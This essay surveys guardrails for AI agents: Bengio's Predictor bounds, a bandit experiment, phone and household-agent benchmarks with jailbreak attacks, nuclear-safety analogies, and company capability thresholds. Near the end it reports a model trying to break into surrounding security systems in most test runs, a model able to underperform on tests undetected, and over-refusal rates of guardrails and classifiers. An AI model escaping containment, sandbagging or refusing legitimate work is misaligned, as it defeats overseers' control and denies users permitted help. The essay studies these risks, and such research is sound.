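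Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior assesses hazards correctly. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announces the paper, also excludes deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes and larger agentic systems that use the Predictor. The Predictor in the folder example has too little information. It has no hidden goal, and nobody misuses the system.

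The paper's accuracy claims hold in the limit of unlimited data and computation. Until then, it recommends conservative margins and abstaining when the approximation may be poor. More computation can bring the Predictor closer to the posterior, but correcting a posterior that lacks the relevant facts requires better data or a better prior. The 2024 bound deals with some of these cases because it accounts for a theory even when the theory's weight is small.

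The designers also have to define the harmful event. The authors concede that finding a definition that withstands deliberate attempts to exploit it would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

### When refusing causes harm

Because the guardrail measures harm relative to abstaining, abstaining always has a $\Delta$ of zero. This works well if abstaining means doing nothing and doing nothing is safe. According to the paper, settings where abstaining has its own risks need separate analysis, and an agent needs a conservative default action.

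For a single action, the relative measure can help. Suppose a disk is failing, and the user has a 30% chance of losing work if the agent does nothing. An emergency copy reduces the risk to 2%. A guardrail with a fixed limit of 1% blocks the copy, which leaves the risk at 30%. The log-odds guardrail allows it, because copying is safer than doing nothing.

However, the comparison covers only the designated harm. If that harm is lost work, the guardrail ignores a missed deadline or a service that stays offline. It also compares each action only with abstention, so it would allow a repair that reduced the risk from 30% to 20% even if a better one would reduce it to 2%. The limit for a whole deployment has a similar weakness. A medical system that harms many patients with bad advice can meet the limit if a system that never answers would leave just as many untreated.

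Sometimes a guardrail has no neutral default. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest asking such a system whether steering left would avoid a child crossing the road. Withholding the steering command also carries a risk, which depends on what the car does next. A useful guardrail would have to compare that outcome with the outcomes of the available manoeuvres, which requires accurate predictions for all of them. An upper bound on the danger of steering left is not enough, because braking or driving straight on may be worse.

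LawZero's announcement claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This claim is about hidden goals, and the idea is that training a Predictor to be honest should also make it unlikely to deceive. There can still be a trade-off between safety and usefulness, because the recommended margins and abstentions block some actions that the exact posterior would allow.

### Objections to learning by prediction alone

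*Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* criticizes an earlier version of the design, arguing that a system can't learn which things cause which without acting or making causal assumptions, however much data it has. A reader replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally precede effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The author answered that a system relying on these would index human knowledge instead of doing science.

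The objection can matter for ordinary commands, even though a guardrail may not need to discover new science. Suppose people have safely deleted thousands of folders named "old" because they always checked the contents first. Deletions by an agent that doesn't check could be much riskier. If the records don't mention the checks, they may not be enough to tell whether the name or the checking made the deletions safe. The posterior average then depends heavily on the prior, while the most pessimistic plausible theory gives the higher risk estimate. The 2026 paper accepts that data can't distinguish some causal models.

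The same critic worries that a system asked how to cure cancer might recommend building an AI agent to do it. The guardrail partly addresses this by estimating the effects of releasing each output, but it works only if the Predictor's estimates reflect that danger.

*Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* raises the more general objection that the best predictor of the data may be a model that pursues goals, because goal-seeking systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb. A reader objected that developers normally fit predictors to past observations and then extrapolate, so the predictor contains no agent trying to make its predictions come true. The reply was that fitting the data might itself select such an agent. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) is more optimistic, arguing that a model is more likely to adopt prediction as its intended objective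 because prediction is simple.

This dispute is about the size of $C$ in the 2026 theorem. Forbidding rewards for consequences removes one reason for training to favour dangerous Predictors. But if goal-seeking networks predict better, training could favour them anyway, and $C$ could be large. The authors would reply that such a network still has to make many coordinated errors about harm, and that training penalises those errors.

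### Building the Predictor

The 2026 paper is theoretical and leaves tests of its main assumptions to future work. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described work on the system as under way, with much left to do, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described it as under construction in November. LawZero has published experiments in which existing language models detected that researchers had masked their internal activity or added noise to it, but these experiments don't measure how closely a Predictor approximates a posterior.

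The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that developers can attach to existing models. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio has said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. If he is right, LawZero would need the resources to train a Predictor on the scale of the most capable models, so its guardrails wouldn't be much cheaper than the agents they check.

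## Controlled experiments on guardrails, harm and usefulness

Researchers need to know the true harm probability of each action to check whether a bound is sound or tight. They can know it in a small invented world, but with an agent that operates a phone, they can only measure how many harmful actions get through and how much work gets done. Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds from their 2024 theorems in such a world, a game with ten options and no language model.

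### The exploding bandit

In a *bandit* problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between several options, called arms after the lever of a slot machine, and each arm pays a random reward. This game has ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either on or off, and the agent knows which are on. It doesn't know which features pay, because that depends on a hidden list of ten yes-or-no values. An arm's average reward is the number of its switched-on features that pay, and single rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1:

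$$r(a) \sim \mathcal{N}(f_a \cdot v^*,\, 1)$$

Here $f_a$ gives the features of arm $a$, and $v^*$ is the hidden list. A computer draws both at random for each episode.

If a single reward exceeds a threshold $E$, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The researchers set $E$ to the average reward that the best arm can be expected to have, which works out at about 4.1. An arm's chance of exploding then depends on its average reward:

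| Average reward of the arm | Chance of explosion per step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09% |
| 2 | 1.7% |
| 3 | 13% |
| 4 | 45% |
| 5 | 81% |

The most rewarding arms are therefore the most dangerous. This imitates situations in which the user's goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory. The agent starts by treating them as equally likely and updates their weights with Bayes' rule after each reward. It favours arms with a high expected reward but sometimes tries others. If one arm's expected reward is 2 points higher than another's, the agent is about 2.7 times as likely to choose it. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm.

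The researchers compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, with several values of the threshold $C$. The first uses the posterior average, and the second uses the maximum over the plausible set. The third uses the i.i.d. rule, even though its assumptions fail here because the agent's choices change as it learns and different lists can predict the same rewards. The fourth uses the true harm probability, which the other guardrails don't have access to.

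### Deaths and rewards

Even the cheating guardrail had a high death rate when $C$ was 0.1, though it had almost none when $C$ was small enough. A 10% limit on each step is a weak limit on a whole episode. If every step had a 10% risk, the agent would survive one step with probability 0.9 and all 25 with probability $0.9^{25}$, or about 0.07. The chance of dying would be

$$1-(1-0.1)^{25} \approx 0.93$$

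If $E$ is 4.1, the riskiest arm that the cheating guardrail allows has a 1.7% chance of exploding. In the worst case, the agent chooses such an arm at each of 25 steps, and the total chance of an explosion is about 35%. Keeping the total below 10% would require a limit of about 0.4% per step.

With the posterior average as the guardrail, the agent never died at small values of $C$. At larger values it died often, and it generally earned less than with the cheating guardrail.

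The results for the plausible set depended mostly on $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected an arm and the agent often died. Taking more risk increased reward up to a point, but with $C$ at 0.1 and a high $\alpha$, early deaths began to reduce total reward. When $\alpha$ was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so the agent rarely died but got little reward, even at larger values of $C$. At intermediate values of $\alpha$, the guardrail performed much like the posterior average, sometimes with less reward and more deaths and sometimes the reverse. The i.i.d. rule was about as cautious as the plausible set with a low $\alpha$.

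The first step of an episode helps to explain these results. All 1,024 lists start with the same weight, so if $\alpha$ is below 1/1,024, they are all in the plausible set. In one of them, every feature pays, so an arm's average reward equals its number of switched-on features. With $C$ at 0.1, the guardrail therefore rejects every arm with more than two switched-on features. In about 57% of episodes, this rules out all ten arms, and the episode ends before the agent acts. In the other episodes, the first arm the agent tries can only provide evidence about one or two of the ten hidden values, which does little to get the remaining arms accepted by the guardrail.

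The posterior average is much more permissive at this point. It allows arms with up to four switched-on features, and about 99% of episodes have at least one such arm. The i.i.d. rule blocks the same arms as the full plausible set, because when all the weights are equal, the largest product belongs to the list with the highest harm probability.

A large $\alpha$, by contrast, can leave the true list out of the set. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, only ten of the 1,024 equally weighted lists can enter the set at the first step. The choice of which ten is arbitrary, so the true list has about a 1% chance of being among them.

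For a 1% chance of failure, the theorem requires $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00001. A guarantee this strong makes the guardrail severely overcautious in this game. But the game penalizes caution unusually heavily, because the useful arms are the dangerous ones and the agent begins with no evidence. An agent with a long record of mostly harmless office work might lose much less to overcaution.

The game is easy in other ways, because the true theory is always among the 1,024 and a computer can calculate every posterior weight exactly. The results therefore don't show how the bound would perform if the true theory were missing or if a neural network had to search for the most pessimistic theory.

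### Sound on average, but not where it matters

In a second test, the agent chose arms uniformly at random, and the researchers switched off rejections and explosions. Over 10,000 episodes, they measured how often the maximum harm probability over the plausible set was at least as high as the true harm probability.

The theorem guarantees a rate of at least $1-1{,}024\,\alpha$, so it guarantees nothing once $\alpha$ reaches about 0.001. The measured rate was well above the guarantee at larger values of $\alpha$, but this was because of the less dangerous actions. When $\alpha$ was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the harm from actions with a true harm probability of 0.5.

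An upper bound on harm probability can easily be sound when the true probability is close to zero. Suppose 90 of 100 actions have almost no risk and the other ten have a 50% risk. A rule that assigns 5% to every action is sound for 90% of them but underestimates the risk of every dangerous one. Researchers testing soundness therefore have to report results for dangerous actions separately. They can do this in the bandit experiment because they know each arm's true risk.

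### A phone agent with a 5% target

The experiments with language-model agents use other kinds of guardrail. CORA, the conformal guardrail that Feng and colleagues built for phone agents, uses two models. The Guardian scores the risk of each proposed tap, swipe or text entry. If the score is above the calibrated threshold, the Diagnostician can abort the task, tell the agent to reconsider, or ask the user to confirm.

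The researchers tested the threshold on 1,075 steps with a target harm rate of 5%. The guardrail executed 967 of the steps (about 90%) and passed the rest to the Diagnostician. Of the executed steps, 26 were harmful, which is 2.4% of all 1,075 steps and less than half the target. The paper calls these steps both a calibration pool and a holdout set, so it isn't clear whether the researchers checked the threshold on fresh data.

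The 2.4% rate is also surprisingly low, since the standard theory predicts an expected rate of at least 4.8% with this many labelled cases. This may be because many steps had nearly identical scores, so a slightly higher threshold would have let through a large group of harmful steps at once.

The conformal method picks the most permissive threshold that meets the target, which may not strike a good balance between harm and usefulness. Here the calibrated threshold was 0.952. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would have blocked 45 more steps, 20 of them harmful. Many users would accept 25 unnecessary interruptions to avoid 20 harmful actions.

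In a test of the whole system at the same threshold, the Diagnostician raised the rate of executed harm to 5.7%, above the target. If both results come from the same 1,075 steps, the Diagnostician released 36 steps that the Guardian had stopped, and about 35 of them were harmful. The conformal guarantee covers only the actions that the threshold lets through, so it no longer holds if another model can overrule a refusal.

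### Harmful tasks and false alarms

Feng and colleagues also wrote 150 harmful phone tasks and 150 harmless ones. In some of the harmful tasks, the user asks the agent to do something harmful, such as share another person's private data. In others, a pop-up is designed to redirect the agent, or the agent is likely to make a mistake, such as buying an app by accident.

On the harmful tasks, the agent executed harmful actions in 4.4% of all steps with CORA, compared with 3.6% for the same base agent without it. As a share of executed steps, harmful actions were 5.3% with CORA and 6.4% without it. The two comparisons differ because the agent executed a larger share of its steps with CORA. The paper calls this share the "Goal Achievement Rate", although executing a step doesn't mean the agent achieved its goal.

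Some figures in this comparison can't be right. For GPT-5 mini without a guardrail, the paper reports harm in 0.40% of all steps but 0.34% of executed steps. Only executed steps can count as harmful, so the rate among executed steps can't be lower than the rate among all steps. Small differences between the systems therefore deserve little weight.

CORA's false alarm rate depended heavily on the test. In the 150 harmless tasks, it called the Diagnostician on only 0.42% of steps. On MobileRisk, a separate set of tests for phone agents, CORA caught 76% of the risky cases, while the unguarded base agent caught 44%. But CORA also wrongly flagged 54% of the safe cases, about twice the base agent's 26%.

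The researchers tested whether CORA prevents useful work by running 20 safe tasks from another benchmark. The base agent completed six with its earlier settings and eight with CORA. A difference of two tasks could easily be chance, but the results showed no sign of a large loss.

In the 300-task tests, another language model labeled which steps were harmful. For two of the three kinds of harm, it was instructed to answer "no" when the evidence was unclear, so it may have missed some harmful steps. Nobody knows the true harm probability of a single tap on a phone either, so experiments like these can show whether a guardrail meets its target on average, but not how tight a bound is for a particular action.

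### Fixed rules instead of probabilities

Some guardrails don't estimate probabilities. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, study *symbolic guardrails*, which are rules written in ordinary program code. For example, before an airline agent cancels a ticket, the code checks whether the ticket belongs to the customer who is asking. If it doesn't, the code blocks the cancellation, however confident the agent is.

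The researchers tested such rules on 50 airline-booking tasks, 100 tasks for an in-car assistant and 300 tasks with medical records. In every run, the agent's instructions included the full policy. The second column shows the share of tasks in which the agent broke at least one of the enforceable rules when no code enforced them.

| Tasks and model | Tasks with violations, no guardrail | Success without guardrail | Success with guardrail |
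|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Violations dropped to zero with the guardrail, but this was guaranteed because the same code blocked violations in the guarded runs and counted them in the unguarded ones. More informatively, the guardrail didn't reduce the number of tasks the agents completed. The improvements for the in-car assistant and for medical records were statistically significant, while the two airline results could be due to chance. The guarded medical agent's advantage over a different unguarded version, which had more general tools and succeeded 64% of the time, was not significant.

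A refusal can help because the agent gets an error message identifying the rule it broke. It can then look for an acceptable way to finish the task instead of stopping with the wrong result. In the bandit, by contrast, the episode ended when the guardrail rejected every arm. How much a refusal reduces usefulness therefore depends partly on what the agent can do next.

The rules also prevented violations when users tried to manipulate the agent. Without the guardrail, the agent broke an enforceable rule in 62% of 50 medical tasks designed to provoke violations. The guardrail blocked all such violations, because a persuasive message doesn't change the result of a check on who owns a record.

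A fixed rule effectively puts an upper bound of zero on the probability of one specific violation, provided the code and its data are correct. It doesn't put the same bound on harm, because an agent can follow every rule and still do damage that no rule covers. Writing the rules also requires domain knowledge. Hong and colleagues left out ten enforceable medical rules because they lacked the expertise to specify details such as the correct dosage units for different drugs.

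Across the three sets of tasks, code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%), nearly all with simple checks. The other 33 included requirements that depend on judgement, such as not offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. The researchers suggest that a company could replace this requirement with a precise rule that a program can enforce, such as blocking compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". The company would then avoid the difficult prediction of whether a customer is asking for compensation, but its program would be more overcautious and would refuse a customer who writes "I want my money back".

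These results apply to agents with a narrow job and a limited set of tools. Of the 80 safety benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 61% gave the agent no explicit safety requirements and another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". A programmer must decide what such a goal means before turning it into a check.

### What false refusals cost

Direct measurements of false refusals come from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*. They attached six guardrails to an agent that does household tasks in a simulator. The agent received 300 safe instructions, and 300 dangerous ones that the researchers had disguised with five kinds of *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. These are some of the results with GPT-4o as the agent's planner:

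| Guardrail | Safe instructions refused | Safe tasks completed | Attacks that ended in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.8% | 47.7% |
| AgentSpec | 3.4% | 63.8% | 35.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, checking plans | 21.7% | 53.0% | 21.2% |
| EMBGuard, checking plans | 31.1% | 45.8% | 19.6% |
| RoboSafe | 91.0% | 11.3% | 5.8% |

AgentSpec checks each action against fixed rules, and RoboSafe uses a language model to write safety conditions and check each action against them. The two guardrails in the middle are models trained to recognise danger, and both read only text in these runs.

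RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but it refused nine out of ten safe instructions, which puts it close to the guardrail that refuses everything. Whether this is acceptable depends on how common attacks are. If 1% of instructions were attacks, about 126 fewer tasks would be completed for each harm RoboSafe prevented, compared with about eight for AgentSpec. But AgentSpec would let through roughly six times as much harm, so a user who feared a house fire might still prefer RoboSafe.

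More safety doesn't always require more refusals. When Llama Guard checked the text of the instruction instead of the finished plan, it refused 2.7% of safe instructions, and 20.1% of attacks ended in harm. It was slightly safer than the version that checked plans and made about one-eighth as many false refusals. Both results improved because it was better at telling dangerous instructions from safe ones. Lowering a threshold alone would have reduced harm but increased refusals.

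A guardrail can also preserve useful work while preventing little harm. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) gave a computer-using agent 45 ordinary tasks and changed the files or settings around them so that a convenient shortcut would cause damage. Without a guardrail, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With the best guardrail, it still completed 28 safely, but unsafe completions fell only to 15.

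The same guardrail had classified about 80% of individual actions correctly in a separate test, though its accuracy dropped substantially on actions from the modified tasks. In those tasks, the request is harmless and the action usually looks like progress. To detect the danger, the guardrail has to use information about the computer's current state, such as the existence of an unrelated file that the agent is about to overwrite.

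## Practice in nuclear safety and in AI release decisions

Engineers relied on pessimistic estimates long before anyone proposed guardrails for AI agents. US nuclear regulators prescribed pessimistic accident calculations in 1974 and allowed realistic ones in 1988, after years of experiments. More recently, AI companies have begun to treat some of their models as dangerous because they can't rule out the danger.

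### A reactor that loses its cooling water

Water carries heat away from the fuel in most power reactors. If a large pipe breaks and the water escapes, an emergency system has to pump in more before the fuel overheats. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires the owner of each water-cooled reactor to calculate what would happen after such a break. Under section 50.46 of its rules, the calculation must show that the metal tubes around the fuel, called *cladding*, would stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) and that oxidation would not go deeper than 17% of their thickness.

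From 1974, an annex called Appendix K required this calculation to include pessimistic features. For example, the owner had to assume that the reactor was running 2% above its licensed power when the pipe broke. The owner did not have to work out how uncertain the result was, because the pessimistic features were meant to cover the uncertainty.

Combining several pessimistic assumptions can produce a figure far above any likely outcome. Suppose a realistic calculation gives a peak temperature of 1,850°F, with five independent sources of error that each have a standard deviation of 50°F. An engineer who sets each error at its 95th percentile, the level it exceeds only 5% of the time, adds 82°F five times and gets 2,261°F, which is over the limit. The five errors will rarely all be that large at once. If they are normally distributed, the 95th percentile of the peak temperature is only 2,034°F,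 so the engineer would be rejecting a plant that is comfortably within the limit.

### Why the NRC allowed realistic models

By 1988, research had confirmed that cladding temperatures in a real accident would be much lower than those calculated under Appendix K. The NRC announced in the Federal Register (1988) that plant owners could use realistic models instead. Owners who do this must compare the model with experimental data, estimate its uncertainty, and show that the plant would very probably stay within the limits. The NRC accepts the 95th percentile as meeting this standard. The limits stayed the same, as the NRC's safety advisers noted in a letter that year.

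The old calculations had limited how much power some plants could produce. The NRC expected that those plants could now raise their output by up to about 5% before other equipment limited them. It estimated that this would save $18 million to $127 million in replacement energy per plant. Some other plants could save several million dollars a year in fuel and operating costs.

A plant that produces 5% more power has less margin below the temperature limit and could release up to 5% more radioactive material in a meltdown. The NRC judged the added risk negligible and pointed out that large pipe breaks are so rare that the choice of model hardly affects public risk. One commenter argued that the change was illegal because it rested only on cost savings, and that there was nothing wrong with large safety margins. The NRC replied that the margins had served the public well in 1974, when engineers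 knew much less, but that keeping them now could use up money that would do more for safety elsewhere.

Pessimistic assumptions about one accident can also make another more likely. Neutrons from the fuel gradually make the steel reactor vessel brittle, so a sudden rush of cold water could crack it. Designers can rearrange the fuel so that fewer neutrons reach the vessel wall, but this concentrates more power in other parts of the core, and the design may then exceed temperature limits under a pessimistic calculation. The NRC counted the freedom to protect the vessel this way as a safety benefit of realistic models. It also warned that the old methods didn't accurately predict what would happen in an accident, and so might lead to worse emergency systems and operating procedures. Similarly, a guardrail that blocks an emergency copy from a failing disk can cause the data to be lost.

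### A pessimistic model with an optimistic part

One of the formulas that Appendix K accepted, the Dougall-Rohsenow correlation, turned out not to be pessimistic under some conditions. It estimates how quickly heat leaves the cladding, and later research showed that it can overestimate this rate, which makes the fuel look cooler than it would be. The NRC removed the formula from its list but let existing users keep it, because comparisons with the NRC's own realistic computer models showed that their calculations as a whole were still very pessimistic.

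So the NRC used accurate models to confirm that the pessimistic ones were sound. Without the accurate models, it would have had no good way to tell whether the pessimistic parts of a calculation outweighed the optimistic part. An owner would lose permission to use the formula where it was too optimistic if later changes to the owner's model lowered the calculated temperature by 50°F or more.

Several companies wanted to report only the errors that had made their calculated temperatures too low. The NRC refused, because a large error in either direction casts doubt on the whole model. It also doesn't let errors cancel, so if an owner finds one mistake that raised the result by 40°F and another that lowered it by 40°F, they count as 80°F and the owner has to report them within 30 days. The same reasoning applies to a guardrail that greatly overestimates the risk of a harmless command. The only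 direct harm is the refusal, but the cause of the overestimate might produce an underestimate for some other command.

The NRC kept Appendix K as an option because it didn't want to force a realistic analysis on owners who would gain nothing from it. eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50* shows it still in the regulations in August 2026. A plant that can't use more power loses nothing by using a loose bound, and it avoids the expense of a better model.

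Sometimes a better instrument is enough to tighten a bound, without any new knowledge of how accidents develop. The owner of the Comanche Peak plant proposed to use a new flow meter that measured reactor power to within about 1%, which made the 2% allowance larger than necessary. According to the NRC (1998), the meter would let the plant produce about 1% more power without a new accident analysis. A general rule later announced in the Federal Register (2000) lets any owner apply a reduced margin.

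### Fifty-nine simulated accidents

A realistic simulation of a pipe break has too many uncertain inputs to try every combination. Many analysts use a method based on a theorem by the statistician Samuel Wilks. They draw a random value for every input from its assumed distribution, run the simulation, and record the peak temperature. After 59 runs, the highest recorded temperature is an upper bound on the 95th percentile of peak temperature, with 95% confidence.

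The formula for harmless trials applies here too, with a run above the 95th percentile counting as a failure. The probability that all 59 runs stay below that percentile is only $0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$. The formula doesn't depend on the number of uncertain inputs, so a simulation with 100 of them needs no more runs than a simulation with two.

Wilks' bound is fairly loose. Hallee and Metzroth (2017) tested it in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* on distributions whose percentiles they could calculate. In one case, the method with 59 runs gave 2.313, 41% above the true 95th percentile of 1.645. They warn that such overestimates may make results overly conservative.

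In the invented plant above, where the total error has a standard deviation of about 112°F, the highest of 59 runs would average about 2,109°F. That is 75°F above the true 95th percentile but 152°F below the stacked figure. The plant would usually pass, but about 5% of the time the highest run would exceed 2,200°F by chance, and the owner would wrongly conclude that the plant breaks the limit.

More runs reduce this overcaution. With 93 runs, the second-highest temperature is a valid bound at the same confidence, and the invented plant would fail only about 0.3% of the time. The analyst must choose the number of runs in advance, because repeating the 59 runs until the plant passes would invalidate the guarantee.

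Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, built the method into a procedure called ASTRUM and applied it to a significant number of operating plants, according to *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*. Kloos and Pointner (2016), in *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion*, describe a similar standard that requires the cladding to stay below 1,200°C with a probability of at least 95%.

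Wilks's method bounds what the simulation predicts, which may differ from what the reactor would do. If the simulation leaves out something that blocks the flow of water, or if the analysts assume too narrow a range for an input, all 59 runs contain the same mistake. The method saves a great deal of computing, but it still needs a good model of how the accident unfolds, because analysts cannot observe 59 real accidents instead.

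For a nuclear reactor, the 5% chance of exceeding the limit applies only if the pipe breaks. If a break had a probability of one in 10,000 per year, the chance of a break that also overheated the cladding would be at most one in 200,000 per year. An AI agent, however, might propose a risky command every day, so a guardrail that accepted a 5% chance of harm each time would be reckless.

### When a company can't rule out danger

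Large AI companies have policies that define dangerous capabilities and require stronger safeguards for models that have them. Anthropic's 2025 policy also required these safeguards for any model that the company had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold for those capabilities, so the burden of proof was on showing that a model was safe.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied this rule to Claude Opus 4. The threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than the previous model on tasks that stand in for parts of this work, such as acquiring a virus. Some outside testers also found its behaviour qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested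 before. Anthropic had not determined that the model crossed the threshold but could not rule it out, so it released the model with its "ASL-3" safeguards.

These safeguards included classifiers, separate language models that check the input and output and block harmful material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Organisations that Anthropic had vetted could get exemptions, and the company tightened security to prevent theft of the model. Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

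In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026.

OpenAI's next level, "Critical", applies in cybersecurity if a model can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for its unreleased model Astra. It based this on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements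 and extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent.

By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. The model had a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated because the model may have encountered some of the flaws in training. Stronger evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory, where experts supervised but gave no technical advice. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model took 29 hours to break out of the protections of a browser version that lacked some of the usual defences, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

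The evidence was mixed. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Someone could reasonably have waited for more evidence, and a precautionary rule makes a practical difference in such cases.

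### Precaution without a number

None of these announcements gives a probability of harm. They assess what the model can do and then whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but didn't say how large the remaining risk was.

To estimate that risk, the company would need to know how many people would attempt an attack, how much the model would help them, how often the safeguards would fail and how much damage would follow. The precautionary rule lets the company act without any of these figures, which is an advantage because some of them may be impossible to estimate well. But without the figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the safeguards are too weak or much stronger than necessary.

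The rule works somewhat like a plausible set. If it remains plausible that the model is over the threshold, the company acts as though it is. But a plausible set needs a value of $\alpha$, and the announcements give no equivalent figure. A company that dismisses a 10% chance would release models that a company with a 0.1% standard would restrict, and both could describe their rule in the same words.

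Anthropic notes that determining whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longer as the model gets closer to it. Confirming that an agent's harm rate is below a permitted limit also takes longer when the rate is only just below it. Precaution therefore saves the most effort in borderline cases, which is also where it is most likely to restrict a model unnecessarily.

Both companies restricted some uses instead of withholding the whole model, which limited how much users lost. A person who wants help with a spreadsheet loses little if the model refuses to design a virus. A guardrail that only allows or blocks commands has no such middle option, although it could be designed to ask the user to confirm or to suggest a safer command.

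### What the safeguards cost users

Safeguards most clearly hinder people whose legitimate work resembles an attack. Security researchers often write a small program that exploits a flaw to prove that it is real and needs fixing. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with its default safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives approved defenders wider access. For simulated attacks that test an organisation's defences, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

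The default safeguards therefore block nearly all of this work, and the programme restores most of it by adding information about the user. A classifier given only the request can't distinguish a defender from a criminal, but checking the user's identity and purpose lets the company set a much lower bound on the risk. These checks can fail, and OpenAI lists stolen accounts among the threats it considers.

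In biology, OpenAI measured the model's own refusals, without the monitors that also check its answers:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe response to severely dangerous requests | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Safe response to requests with both good and bad uses | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless requests not wrongly refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

Unsafe responses to severely dangerous requests fell from 5.7% with Sol to 0.2% with Astra, while false refusals rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. Many people would accept that trade-off. Astra also did better than GPT-5.5 on all three measures, so part of the improvement came from being better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones.

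False refusals are more common when the subject is harder. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the research behind Anthropic's safeguards, reports that classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one general knowledge test but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection. This suggests that the same protection would block fewer harmless questions as classifiers get better at chemistry, though larger classifiers also need more computing power. Anthropic says it significantly reduced false positives before deploying its classifiers.

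*BioFirewall* (2026) shows how much refusals can differ between models from one company. It tested several Claude models on biological sequences, some of toxins and some harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% and 7%, respectively. The difference on toxins could be due to chance, but the difference on harmless sequences is far too large for that. Claude Haiku 4.5 objected to only one sequence, a harmless one, on the grounds that it contained invalid codes.

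Less is public about computing costs. Anthropic described the overhead of its classifiers as "moderate". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a "significant compute cost" for monitoring every Astra task that uses tools. A customer can't tell from these descriptions how much of the price of an answer pays for safety checks.

OpenAI also warned users that its monitors might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review a paused action and let the agent continue. In programs that use the model directly, the task stops. The monitor runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step first, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. Checking every step in advance would prevent some of this harm but make the agent slower.

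### Where the comparison with reactors fails

Nuclear engineers can test their models against experiments. The NRC's 1988 decision relied on years of tests in scaled-down reactors, and one full-scale test had already shown more safety margin than the smaller ones suggested. The models calculate a temperature, which engineers compare with a numerical limit.

AI companies can run comparable experiments in parts of cybersecurity, where experts can let a model attack real software in a laboratory. In biology they mostly rely on substitutes, because nobody can ethically test whether a novice with a chatbot can produce a weapon. For one test, in which a model predicts how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve, OpenAI says that even setting a threshold is difficult. It based its threshold partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Another test was meant to hide from the models that each question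 had only one right answer among five. Some early versions of the model inferred this from a variable name that included "single_true".

A reactor also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. The system card reports that Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught when researchers instructed it to. The card also states that observing no failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings.

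People who want to misuse a model add a further difficulty because they can keep trying requests until one gets past the safeguards. Pipe breaks in a reactor are accidents, so nobody has picked them to exploit the weakest part of the emergency cooling system.

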